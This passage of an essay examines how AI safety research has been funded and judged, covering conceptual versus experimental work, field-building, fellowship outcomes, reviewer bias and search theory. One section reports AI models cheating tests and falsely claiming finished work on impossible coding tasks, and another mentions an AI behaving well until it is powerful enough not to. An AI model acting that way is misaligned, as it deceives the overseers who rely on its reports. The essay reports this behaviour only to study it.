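The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a general explanation for this difficulty in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Work that aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text, is the easiest to evaluate. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret results and decide which experiments are worth doing, but they can test their ideas against new data or check a proof. He counts mathematics as normal science and thinks people have a fairly good record of judging it.

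Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and long-range predictions are examples, because the answer isn't available when someone has to judge the work. Disagreements in these subjects are common and can last a very long time. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't fit the definition because people could test its predictions.

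Carlsmith lists MIRI's work on logical uncertainty as an example of conceptual research, but by his definition it is only partly conceptual. A trained reader can check the proofs, as the reviewer who found the gaps did. But no proof can show that a paper's initial definition of good reasoning is right, or that it matters for safety. The 2016 reviewers therefore had much stronger grounds for their judgments of the mathematics than for their judgments of its importance.

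According to Carlsmith, people in philosophy often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. A funder could use that agreement to find good researchers without knowing who was right. This approach would have been of limited help in 2016, because MIRI and the reviewers disagreed about the quality of the work as well as its conclusions.

He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader deciding whether to trust a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can ask about the authors' reputations and who reviewed the book, as most people have to do for subjects they don't know well. Open Philanthropy mostly tried the first approach with MIRI in 2016 and relied more on the second in 2017.

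The second approach becomes harder when an AI does the research. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to produce sound work, even if they can't check all of it. They may have no such evidence about an AI, which might play to its evaluators' biases or find a way to score well without doing the task. The evaluators might also be unable to interpret its work. They then have to rely more on reading the output, which is their weakest way to judge conceptual research.

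Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they expect that human researchers will eventually do little except steer AI researchers and evaluate their results, much as a funding body evaluates the output of a grant. They point out that choosing between research directions is itself a task with no clear criteria, and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

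They think training makes this worse. If developers reward an AI when people approve of its research, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people miss. Current models already misreport their work when a task is hard enough. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch this in programming by reading and running the code, but they have no equivalent check on a conceptual argument.

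Using more AI reviewers might not help much either. Copies of a model share the same training, so they are likely to share the same blind spots, like the ten reviewers in the earlier example. Scientists have often corrected shared mistakes eventually. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, but physicists abandoned that idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety researchers can rely on the same process, because a company that wrongly concludes its AI is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

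Carlsmith is more hopeful. He suggests first automating experimental research, which people are better at judging, and then using that automated research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reproduce those results with the AI's help. Or they could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they had missed.

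Each of these tests needs an answer that somebody already trusts. Researchers who used the tests to improve their methods would still have to assume that the methods work on questions without such an answer, including whether logical induction matters for AI safety.

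## The defense that fundable work built a credible field and trained researchers

A funder who can't tell which conceptual research is good can still pay to build a field and hope that its members will take on the hard problems later. Defenders of the early funders argue that fundable work made AI safety respectable and that it trained researchers. Either argument could hold without the other, because a paper can win respect for a subject without training anybody, and a student can learn a lot from a project nobody reads.

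### The credibility argument

In 2015, many machine learning researchers dismissed the risks of advanced AI. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A young researcher who studied these risks could look foolish to the people who would later make hiring decisions.

Papers like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described possible accidents in terms machine learning researchers already used, so those researchers could criticize and test the proposals. According to the credibility argument, this made the subject a safer career choice, and more people joined. Those who wanted to work on harder problems could then do so without first defending the whole subject.

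Credibility helps individuals in a similar way. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, the researcher who regretted churning out papers still saw a large benefit in having one good paper. It shows that a newcomer can do research and makes it easier to get the next position.

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy made the field-building argument in 2017. He expected most of the value of grants at the time to come from increasing the number of people who deeply understood both machine learning and the potential risks. The core of MIRI's agent foundations program looked weak by this standard because few AI researchers had taken an interest in it.

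Dewey estimated about a 10% chance that this work, once mature, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. Dewey thought that was enough to justify supporting some of it, especially since other funders were likely to neglect it, but that MIRI was already about the right size.

Dewey also said that to be effective for field-building, a research direction should be among the most promising anyone could think of at the time. Dewey explicitly did not want to justify unpromising research on the grounds that it was attractive.

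Given this condition, the credibility argument fails to defend the funders if the critics are right that accident problems have little to do with what matters, because a respected field would then have grown up around the wrong problems. Dewey didn't think it had, and was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising than MIRI's. The leading example was training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

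Dewey acknowledged that respect is also an unreliable sign of quality. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, but it had won few advocates among professional philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. AI researchers' lack of interest in agent foundations seemed to be better evidence against that work, partly because they were much more interested in other problems MIRI had proposed, such as designing an AI that accepts correction.

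### What the 2015 competition changed

FLI's first grant competition is the obvious place to look for gains in credibility. In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed several changes that the grants might have helped bring about, but the link between the grants and these changes is often weak.

| Change | Connection to the grants |
|---|---|
| 43 peer-reviewed papers | Grantees wrote them, but might have written some anyway |
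| 87 workshops | Grantees organized some and only took part in others |
| A safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016 | The grants supported it |
| Wording similar to FLI's in a National Science Foundation (NSF) call for proposals | Possible, through Stuart Russell |
| A US military research program on AI that can explain its decisions | Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence |
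| More accurate and sympathetic press coverage | Open Philanthropy was unsure how much had changed, or why |

The clearest connection is through the 2016 workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, ran at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field. Steinhardt now has a research group of about nine people at Berkeley, although one workshop can explain only a little of that.

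An NSF program director contacted Russell, partly because of an open letter on research priorities that FLI had published before the competition. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the competition had anything to do with the director contacting him.

If the letter was enough to make AI safety credible, this success is a poor argument for output-based funding. The letter was influential because well-known researchers signed it, and FLI didn't need to fund any papers to get their signatures. Some of the credibility AI safety gained in these years may have come from such endorsements rather than from results.

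Open Philanthropy believed the competition had led researchers in neighboring fields to consider working on safety and had made the subject seem more legitimate. But it didn't know how large these benefits were, and thought its own money had probably added relatively little to them because the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

AI was also improving quickly. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, years earlier than many experts expected. Events like this would have drawn some researchers to AI safety regardless of what FLI funded.

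### What a student learns from an easy problem

The training argument holds even if the work impresses no one outside the field. A student who takes up the problem of the robot and the vase has to choose a measure of how much the robot has changed the room, write the software, and train the robot in simulated rooms. Within days, the student may find that the robot has learned to get around the penalty. The student also learns to tell a real improvement from luck by repeating the training from different random starting points. A supervisor can check each of these steps, so a few experienced people can train many students.

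A student who starts with the five-and-ten problem gets much less feedback. They might spend a year on a new definition of "what would happen if I did otherwise" without finding out whether it is better than the old one. Supervisors are also scarce, because few people have the background for this work.

An easy problem can also lead to a hard one. To find out what the robot has changed, the student may compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. In a simulation, the student can run everything again with the robot switched off. A real robot can't rerun the world, and if it understands itself well enough to predict what it will do, it faces the question behind the five-and-ten problem. A curious student might notice this, but because the simulator allows reruns, the student could also finish the paper without noticing.

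Students pick up bad habits along with skills. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) models how research methods spread when the groups that publish most also train the most successors. One such method is running studies too small to detect an effect reliably, which lets a group publish more but fills the literature with false findings. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned about such studies in 1962, but reviews of psychology decades later found no improvement. Researchers trained on quick, publishable projects may be just as slow to change, even if everyone agrees they should eventually try something harder.

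### Where the trainees went

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is some of the best evidence for the training argument. By 2017, its researchers and students had published papers on how to specify what people value and how to build AI that tolerates its designers' errors. MIRI had proposed both topics, so academic funding had brought new people to at least part of its agenda. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose doctoral supervisors at Berkeley included Russell, now leads a group of about ten at MIT.

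From 2018, Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships for doctoral students in AI. The 2021 class received $1 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy described the 2022 class as having a "broad mandate" to think about which research was likely to be most valuable. It planned one or two gatherings a year where fellows could get to know one another and discuss their work.

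These terms differ greatly from paying for specified papers, but the fellows were students in university departments, which reward publications regardless of the funder's terms.

The training program MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has published the most about its alumni. By early 2026 it had trained 446 fellows, who had co-authored more than 150 papers, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Fellows in its 12-week summer program received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active.

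The program also helps people find jobs. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and passed the first round of interviews since the program. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and one of these two combined it with alignment research.

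A 2025 survey asked alumni what they had gained from the program. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a reference from a mentor with 21. MATS concluded that connections and validation matter most. That is fair if the last three answers are combined, although respondents could presumably give more than one. Fellowships seem to build personal credibility at least as much as skill.

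Among the 106 alumni whose answers MATS broke down by cohort, about 64% had published something since the program and 46% had received funding. Successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the figures for all alumni are probably lower.

Other programs show a similar pattern. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 current and former participants in nine fellowships. Most of those working in AI safety had jobs at nonprofits. More than one in five participants had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up each program's alumni would overstate the number of new researchers. The author classified people quickly and by personal judgment, and advises treating the results as a rough guide.

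These figures support the claim that training programs bring people into AI safety and that many stay. They don't show how many alumni work on hard problems, because someone testing a chatbot for dangerous answers and someone studying the five-and-ten problem both count as working in AI safety.

Information about research topics is less complete. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors in the winter 2023–24 program. One participant estimated that between a third and a half of the projects were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a neural network works by examining its internal parts. MATS reduced this share in later programs. Another participant counted about six mentors studying what it means to be an agent in an early program, and two in a recent program that had more mentors overall.

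One commenter on MATS recruitment wrote that mentors mostly set the requirements for participants, and that MATS influences those requirements indirectly by choosing the mentors. The commenter observed that mentors increasingly want to do experimental research, and argued for selecting people with strong technical skills because most senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. Others reply that the field still has few ideas that seem likely to solve alignment, so training more people to carry out existing ones won't help much.

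MATS began running three programs a year in 2026 and added a track for people who want to start organizations or do field-building. This could multiply the benefits of training, but it also delays them, because someone still has to do the research that the field-building is meant to support.

### How large the field is

In September 2025, about 620 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at 68 organizations, and another 490 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100, respectively. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, and at that rate would reach nearly 800 by December 2026.

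These estimates are rough because they miss many academics and Chinese researchers and rely on guesses about how many people at each organization work on safety. For example, they list 10 people at the Berkeley center, but one of its members put the figure at about 18.

The same data give a rough idea of how much agent foundations has grown. MIRI had about 10 technical staff before it ended that side of its work in 2024. In 2025, the three remaining organizations devoted mainly to agent foundations had about eight people combined, or 1.3% of the technical total. Adding the four people at the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's nonprofit for theoretical work, raises the share to about 2%. In FLI's 2015 competition, the two grants for agent foundations made up 8% of the money for technical research.

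This count covers staff, not money, and leaves out independent researchers such as Wentworth. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* also thought that many approaches to agent foundations were growing. But if large numbers of people were moving from accident problems to agent foundations, organizations devoted to that theory would probably have more than a dozen of them.

Agent foundations isn't the only approach to the hard problems, so counting other approaches would give a higher share. Some people left agent foundations for reasons unrelated to funding. As large language models improved, they came to expect that dangerous AI would resemble existing systems, which made experiments on those systems seem more urgent.

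### How many people would need to move

The training argument can succeed even if most researchers never leave the easy problems. Suppose a funder could pay 10 people to work on a hard problem for ten years, or 100 person-years, but instead uses the money to build a field of 100 people who work on easy problems. If 20 of them switch to the hard problem after five years, they will also have spent 100 person-years on it by the end of the decade, but only 80 if they switch after six.

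So the funder breaks even if a fifth of the field moves to the hard problem halfway through the decade. Building the larger field does better if it attracts many more people than the budget could have paid for directly, or if its training makes them better at the hard problem. It does worse if people move late, or if the hard problem needs one person to think about it for ten straight years. Any useful results on the easy problems also count in its favor.

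People also move in the other direction, as Alice did in Wentworth's example. Suppose that each year 2% of those on easy problems switch to hard ones, and 20% of those on hard problems switch back. The share of people on hard problems then settles at

2 / (2 + 20) ≈ 9%

Doubling the rate at which people arrive raises this to 17%, while cutting the rate at which they leave from 20% to 5% raises it to 29%. A program that trains newcomers well can therefore have little effect on the hard problems if the people who try them soon give up or run out of money.

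One commenter on Wentworth's essay described repeatedly spending months on the hard version of the problem, isolated and without funding, and burning out each time. They felt that funders had failed them, but also saw that more generous funding would attract grifters.

### Does the field recruit the wrong people?

Wentworth doubts that most recruits could ever move to the hard problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he blames the way effective altruism brings people into AI safety. He thinks university clubs have been the main source of recruits in recent years, and that they mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities. In his view, these students lack the technical knowledge to see where to start on the hard problems, so they turn to easier ones. He estimates that seeing where to start takes roughly the ability of a postdoctoral researcher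 in physics, although he has only an undergraduate degree.

If so, the training argument fails for most trainees. Working on easy problems would make them better at easy problems, but might never give them the mathematics and physics they need. Wentworth has tried to train people himself and found no substitute for years of technical study.

Someone writing from the perspective of MATS replied that this was "quite wrong". Only about 20% of participants in its previous four programs had been undergraduates, and around half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, the largest sources of applicants were, in order:

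1. personal recommendations
2. posts on X
3. the AI Safety Fundamentals courses
4. the forum LessWrong
5. the careers organization 80,000 Hours
6. AI safety student groups

This undermines Wentworth's description of MATS, and a later reviewer listed participants' technical background among the checkable facts he got wrong. It doesn't fully answer his argument, though. Someone who applied on a friend's recommendation may have first heard of AI safety in a student club, and a working professional may be an excellent software engineer but no better prepared for the hard problems than an undergraduate. In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, the program put the share of postdocs at about 10% and said it wanted more.

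The way MATS now selects people gives both sides something to work with. For its summer 2026 program, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. Applicants to its track for experimental research got a score out of 1:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, so it counted for 7% of the total. Machine learning engineering counted for 17.5%. MATS also multiplied the score for research skills by 0.60 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. A physicist with perfect marks but distant experience would therefore get

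0.50 × 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.80

while a machine learning researcher with equally good marks and directly relevant experience would get 1. That makes sense for choosing people to run experiments. But it would be an odd way to look for the people Wentworth wants, and MATS has a separate track for theory, to which this formula doesn't apply.

The reading people do before they apply may matter too. One commenter complained that BlueDot, the organization behind the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, had dropped its module on agent foundations. In its short course on why aligning AI is difficult, three fifths of the articles were about training from human or AI feedback. A newcomer could finish such a course without learning that some people consider other problems harder.

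Wentworth's alternative has little evidence behind it either. He says physicists tend to see footholds as soon as they understand the hard problems, and points to the participants at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Those participants had already chosen to work on theory, so they don't show what an average physicist would do. One commenter asked whether physics postdocs make progress on these problems or just "stare at the sheer cliff for longer while thinking".

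Other commenters argued over whether a physicist interested in alignment should do MATS. One thought the program would use up energy and hope that could have gone into original research, and would pressure the physicist to work on easy problems afterward. This commenter thought it would be better to give such people $30,000 a year to think from scratch. Another thought MATS was a good way to hear the arguments for different approaches, and that a participant could drop an unhelpful project at the end. This second commenter also thought some MATS projects were pretty useless, so the dispute was in large part about how easily people leave such work behind.

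### Reviewers who favor their own side

Researchers who do move to hard problems still need jobs and grants, and many of the people who award these will have built their careers on easy problems. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, show that a slight bias among such people can let a mistaken approach persist indefinitely.

Akerlof and Michaillat's model has two schools of thought. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Established scientists train students, who keep their teachers' views for life. A randomly chosen established scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent job. Students from the better school produce better work on average, but the difference is hard to see, and evaluators slightly favor students from their own school. Akerlof and Michaillat suggest the model could also describe grants and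 hiring.

Suppose unbiased reviewers would fund 50% of applicants from the better school and 45% from the worse one. (These figures are illustrative.) A bias of 10% changes the chances as follows:

| Reviewer's school | Better-school applicants funded | Worse-school applicants funded |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 55% | 40.5% |
| Worse | 45% | 49.5% |

If a share s of the reviewers belongs to the better school, that school's applicants have a 45 + 10s percent chance of success, and the other applicants have a 49.5 − 9s percent chance. These are equal when s is about 24%. The better school grows until it takes over if its share is above that, but shrinks toward nothing if its share is below it, even though its work is better and its opponents are no more biased than its own members.

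In general, let α be the chance that an unbiased reviewer rejects someone from the better school, β the chance of accepting someone from the worse school, and ε the bias. The threshold is then

s* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) × ε)]

If the result is negative, which happens when there is no bias or when quality is easy enough to see, the better school wins from any starting point. For example, if unbiased reviewers would fund 40% of worse-school applicants instead of 45%, even biased reviewers from the worse school would fund 45% of applicants from the better school and 44% from their own.

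Weak evidence can therefore keep a false theory alive as well as slow a science down. Michaillat's *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* gives the example of Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who argued in 1887 that an economy can produce more than people are able and willing to buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists ignored it for almost half a century, until the Great Depression showed what was wrong with the old theory. AI safety researchers would like to settle their disagreements without waiting for a disaster.

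Good evidence sometimes has no effect on who gets promoted. In 1961, a surgeon published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than simpler surgery. In 1968, surgeons still used it in 86% of breast cancer operations. Akerlof and Michaillat explain that trainees joined the profession by showing they could perform the operation, regardless of the evidence about its benefits. A field that admits people for their skill at experiments could have the same problem if experiments turned out to be the wrong approach.

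If the critics are right about the hard problems, this model shows how field-building could have made things worse, because each person trained on easy problems may later review other people's work. About 2% of technical staff work on agent foundations or related theory, and a school of that size would be far below the 24% threshold in the example. Wentworth wants physicists who join the field to form a mostly separate community. Under the model, a reason to do this is that they would then review one another.

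However, the model applies equally well if the critics are mistaken. One commenter on Wentworth's essay called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's worst mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real systems. On that view, bringing in reviewers from machine learning rescued AI safety from a small group that was approving its own work.

The model also assumes that nobody moves between schools of thought, but the training argument depends on people making that move. Richard Ngo, for example, moved to agent foundations after working as an engineer at DeepMind. If enough people do the same, the better school can recover from below the threshold.

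It is also unclear how biased reviewers are. Akerlof and Michaillat cite a study of fields in which a star scientist died early. Afterward, the star's collaborators published much less and outsiders published much more, which suggests that the star's circle had been holding outsiders back. *Homophily in grant evaluations* found that reviewers favored applicants of their own gender by about 0.02 points on a 5-point scale, too little to affect many decisions. A preference for one's own school of thought could be much stronger. But in the grant competition described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, the opposite of the model's assumption.

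### Data that could settle the question

A study of whether people move from easy problems to hard ones would need to track everyone who entered AI safety in a given year, including those who later left. It would record each person's main research topic every year, along with their jobs, grants and renewal dates. These records would show how many people made the switch, how long they took, and how many switched back. If switches to easy problems mostly came just before a renewal, that would be evidence for the critics' account of funding.

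The study would need a definition of hard problems, and critics and defenders disagree about which problems are hard. Both sides could classify the same project descriptions, with names and dates removed, and the study could report its results under each classification. If hardly anyone moved to hard problems under either one, the training argument would be much weaker.

Even a high rate of movement wouldn't show that training caused it, because people who join AI safety may be unusually willing to change subjects. MATS ranks its applicants, so it could compare those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups are probably much alike, so a large difference in what they study five years later would be good evidence of the program's effect. Myers used a similar comparison to find out how NIH grants changed what scientists worked on.

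The records couldn't come from publications alone, because a researcher who spends two years on a hard problem and learns only why it is hard may publish nothing, and would then look like someone who had left the field.

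## The defense that the hard problems could not yet be attacked

Training people for the hard problems is useful only if they then have some way to start work on them. The funders' remaining defense is that in 2015 nobody had one, so it made sense to fund problems on which researchers could make progress.

### A reasonable attack

Scientists defended this way of choosing problems long before AI safety existed. In 1964, the biologist Peter Medawar reviewed a book on creativity by the writer Arthur Koestler. According to a reader's review of *The Art of the Soluble* on LibraryThing, Koestler had complained that scientists avoid the big, hard questions. Medawar replied that research is "surely the art of the soluble", adapting the old definition of politics as the art of the possible.

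In the longer passage that Taylor (1991) quotes in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, Medawar said that good scientists study the most important problems "they think they can solve", and that this was why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research. He also warned, in a remark quoted in Todayinsci's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist*, that "dull or piffling" problems have dull or piffling answers, so he wasn't excusing easy work.

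The mathematician Richard Hamming made a similar argument in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. He said nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, even though inventing any of them would bring wealth and fame. He didn't consider them important problems, because he thought a problem was important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it.

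Critics of the funders can quote the same talk. Hamming used to ask colleagues at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He also noticed that great scientists keep in mind 10 or 20 important problems that they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way in.

Hamming's rule gives a yes or a no, but the dispute about AI safety is mostly about degree. A small chance of progress on a very important problem might be worth more than a large chance on a minor one. A mathematical theory covers this choice, and it fits the streetlight joke well.

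### Ten hours to find the keys

Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, traces the theory of optimal search to a US Navy research group that wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines during World War II. The US Coast Guard still uses the theory to plan rescues.

Suppose someone has lost their keys and could search several places. For each place, let p be the chance that the keys are there, a the rate at which a searcher would find them if they were, and t the hours spent looking. In the simplest version, every hour in the right place is as likely to succeed as the one before, so the chance of still having missed the keys shrinks exponentially. The total chance of success is the sum over all places of

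p × (1 − e^(−at))

Suppose a searcher has ten hours to find keys that have a 20% chance of being under the streetlight and an 80% chance of being in the dark park. Under the light, a is 1, so an hour's search would find keys lying there 63% of the time. In the dark, a is 0.05, so an hour's search would find keys lying there 5% of the time.

Each minute should go wherever it is most likely to turn up the keys. At the start that is p × a, which is 0.2 for the light and 0.04 for the dark, so the searcher begins under the light. But every minute there without success makes it less likely that the keys are there. The two places become equally promising when

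0.2 × e^(−t) = 0.04, that is, when t = ln 5 ≈ 1.6 hours

By then the chance that the keys are under the light has fallen from 20% to about 5%. From then on, the searcher should spend about 20 minutes in the dark for every minute in the light. In total, the searcher spends about 2 of the ten hours in the light and 8 in the dark, and finds the keys 44% of the time, compared with 20% when searching only under the light and 31% when searching only in the dark.

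So it can be right to fund the more tractable problems at first but wrong to keep funding only those. The size of that mistake depends on the guesses about p and a.

| Chance keys are in the dark | Rate in light | Rate in dark | Best hours (light / dark) | Success | Success, light only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.05 | 2.0 / 8.0 | 44% | 20% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.005 | 3.9 / 6.1 | 22% | 20% |
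| 80% | 1 | 0.5 | 2.9 / 7.1 | 97% | 20% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.05 | 4.6 / 5.4 | 84% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 / 0 | 13% | 13% |

In the second row, the dark is so hard to search that six hours there add only two percentage points. In the third row, the dark is easier to search, so the searcher should start there. Someone who thinks the keys are probably under the light gains little from leaving it.

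The last row is the most favorable to the funders of 2015. Everything is ten times as hard to find, and the searcher would need to spend 16 hours under the light before it made sense to search in the dark. A young field with many unsolved easy problems could be in this position. But the argument fails if, as Wentworth roughly believes, solving the easy problems has no chance of solving the one that matters. Then p under the light is zero, and the searcher should spend every hour in the dark, however small a is.

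Starting under the light is better only if someone might cut the search short, which is a reasonable worry about AI, or if the work there makes the dark easier to search. Otherwise, a searcher with ten hours could spend the first eight in the dark and do just as well, and ten researchers could split up on the first day, two in the light and eight in the dark.

### When the guesses are wrong

The 44% figure is only as accurate as the searcher's guesses. Hong proves that the plan the searcher estimates to be best can have a lower actual chance of success than another plan. In the first example, if the keys are in the dark, that plan finds them 33% of the time, while a searcher who ignored the light would find them 39% of the time. Hong also shows that the actual and estimated chances both approach certainty if the search goes on long enough, but AI safety researchers may not have that much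 time.

Underestimating the rate in the dark can reduce the chance of success more than overestimating it. If the searcher believes the rate is 0.05 when it is really 0.005, and so spends too long there, the chance of success is 20% instead of a possible 22%. If the rate really is 0.05 but the searcher thinks the dark is hopeless and never goes there, the chance is 20% instead of a possible 44%.

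A searcher who misjudges where the keys are can spend too much time looking in the dark. If there was really an 80% chance that the keys were under the light, a searcher who spent only two hours there would find them 76% of the time instead of 84%.

Hong assumes that physical laws or repeated tests have already established how quickly the searcher would find the target. The Coast Guard, for example, can estimate how often a crew spots a life raft from a given height. Nobody has comparable figures for problems in AI alignment, where people disagree about *a* as much as they do about *p*.

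The exponential rule may be wrong for research too. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in others. The rule implies that the first hour of searching in any place is the most productive, but if Wentworth is right about how long people must study before they see where to begin, the first few years on a hard problem are the least productive. A short effort would then be wasted, and a funder should either pay for a long one or not pay at all.

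### Setting up a lamp

A searcher can also spend time making the dark place easier to search. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, works out how much of this is worthwhile. He proves that a searcher with a fixed amount of time can do no better than to finish any improvements before searching. If time is short enough, the searcher should skip the improvements and search immediately.

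Suppose the searcher has ten hours and looks only in the dark. Each hour spent setting up lamps raises the rate there by 0.05, so after g hours the rate is 0.05 + 0.05g, with 10 − g hours left to search. The chance of finding the keys is highest when the product of the rate and the remaining time is greatest, which happens when g is 4.5. The searcher then looks for 5.5 hours at a rate of 0.275 and, if the keys are there, has a 78% chance of finding them, compared with 39% without the lamps. Since there is an 80% chance that the keys are in the dark, the overall chance of success is 62%, compared with 44% for the best plan without lamps. If the searcher had an hour or less in total, the lamps would not be worth setting up.

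Both sides can claim that their work would make the hard problems easier to attack. Christiano objected to Dai that aligning current models may teach people how to align much more capable ones, in which case work on accident problems would help with the hard ones. MIRI's researchers would say the same of their theory, because they were looking for concepts that would help others see where to begin. A funder in 2015 therefore had to judge whether a finished theory would clarify the problem at all, and whether anyone could finish it in time.

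### Would a finished theory have helped?

Dewey tried to answer the first of these in his 2017 assessment of agent foundations, where he gave the work a 10% chance of helping significantly. He began with about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI, lowered this to about 20% because so few AI researchers were enthusiastic about it, and then halved it after comparing the work with other approaches.

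MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning, derived from principles that are desirable in themselves. Dewey had four reasons to doubt that such a description would be useful:

- He knew of no case in which someone had used one to design a real AI system or fix a problem in it. The closest thing to a finished example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey it inspired them, but he thought this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI expected.
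- Researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning in this way had learned less from it than from other kinds of theory and experiment.
- Ideal reasoning might take too much computing power, and a practical approximation might lose the properties that made it desirable.
- The concepts in the theory might not match how advanced AI works. One can describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal predictor without learning how it might fail.

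Dewey halved his estimate because of a comparison with training AI to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. He didn't think the AI would need to understand human judgment perfectly. As Christiano had argued, even a system with only the vaguest idea of what people want could work out that they would not approve of being killed. A system that was roughly right would ask before doing anything drastic, and people could then correct it.

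Dewey also disagreed with Yudkowsky about warning signs. If the lack of a basic theory did create many hidden dangers, he expected some of them to show up in weaker systems, where researchers looking for them would notice. He accepted that some failures would give no warning, as when an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough not to.

Soares replied that Dewey had summarized MIRI's reasoning decently, but he changed the emphasis. He worried about early design decisions that look minor but make the finished system very hard to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that decision was still a major source of security holes.

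He thought a flawed design would more likely produce a system that didn't work, or one that its makers could see was misaligned but couldn't fix in a reasonable time, than lead straight to catastrophe. He also thought AIXI was a poor test of what theory can do, since it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He considered Shannon's theory of information and Bayesian probability better examples, because engineers use them.

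Dewey asked which failures the theory would prevent. Soares listed several, including an AI that misleads its programmers, but said there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure. He expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once. Basic science often works this way, as Dewey agreed, but that makes the value of any one result very hard to estimate in advance.

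Dewey's 10% assumes that agent foundations first reaches "a high level of maturity", so it is closer to p than to a and leaves out the chance that MIRI would reach that level. If that chance was one in five, the work had a 2% chance of helping. Dewey still wanted somebody to fund it, partly because he considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful and gave weight to their opinions.

### How MIRI judged its own progress

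MIRI's reports on itself are the best evidence on this point. In its review of 2016, MIRI rated the year's progress in five areas and compared the ratings with its earlier predictions.

| Area | Predicted progress | MIRI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematical facts | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| How an agent can trust itself and its successors | Limited | Modest to strong |
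| AI that tolerates its designers' errors | Modest | Limited |
| Specifying what people value | Modest | Weak to modest |

MIRI was grading itself and had reason to be generous, but the differences between its grades are still informative. It gave itself its highest grades on the most abstract problems and its lowest on the two that academics had also taken up, partly because it spent less time on research that year than it had planned.

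The third row shows a small success for Hamming's advice. MIRI had seen no major advance on self-trust since late 2012 and planned to give it less attention until better tools were available. Then logical induction, which Garrabrant had developed for a different problem, solved several open questions about self-trust. Someone who judged in 2015 that the problem could not yet be attacked would have been right about the available tools but wrong about how soon better ones would arrive.

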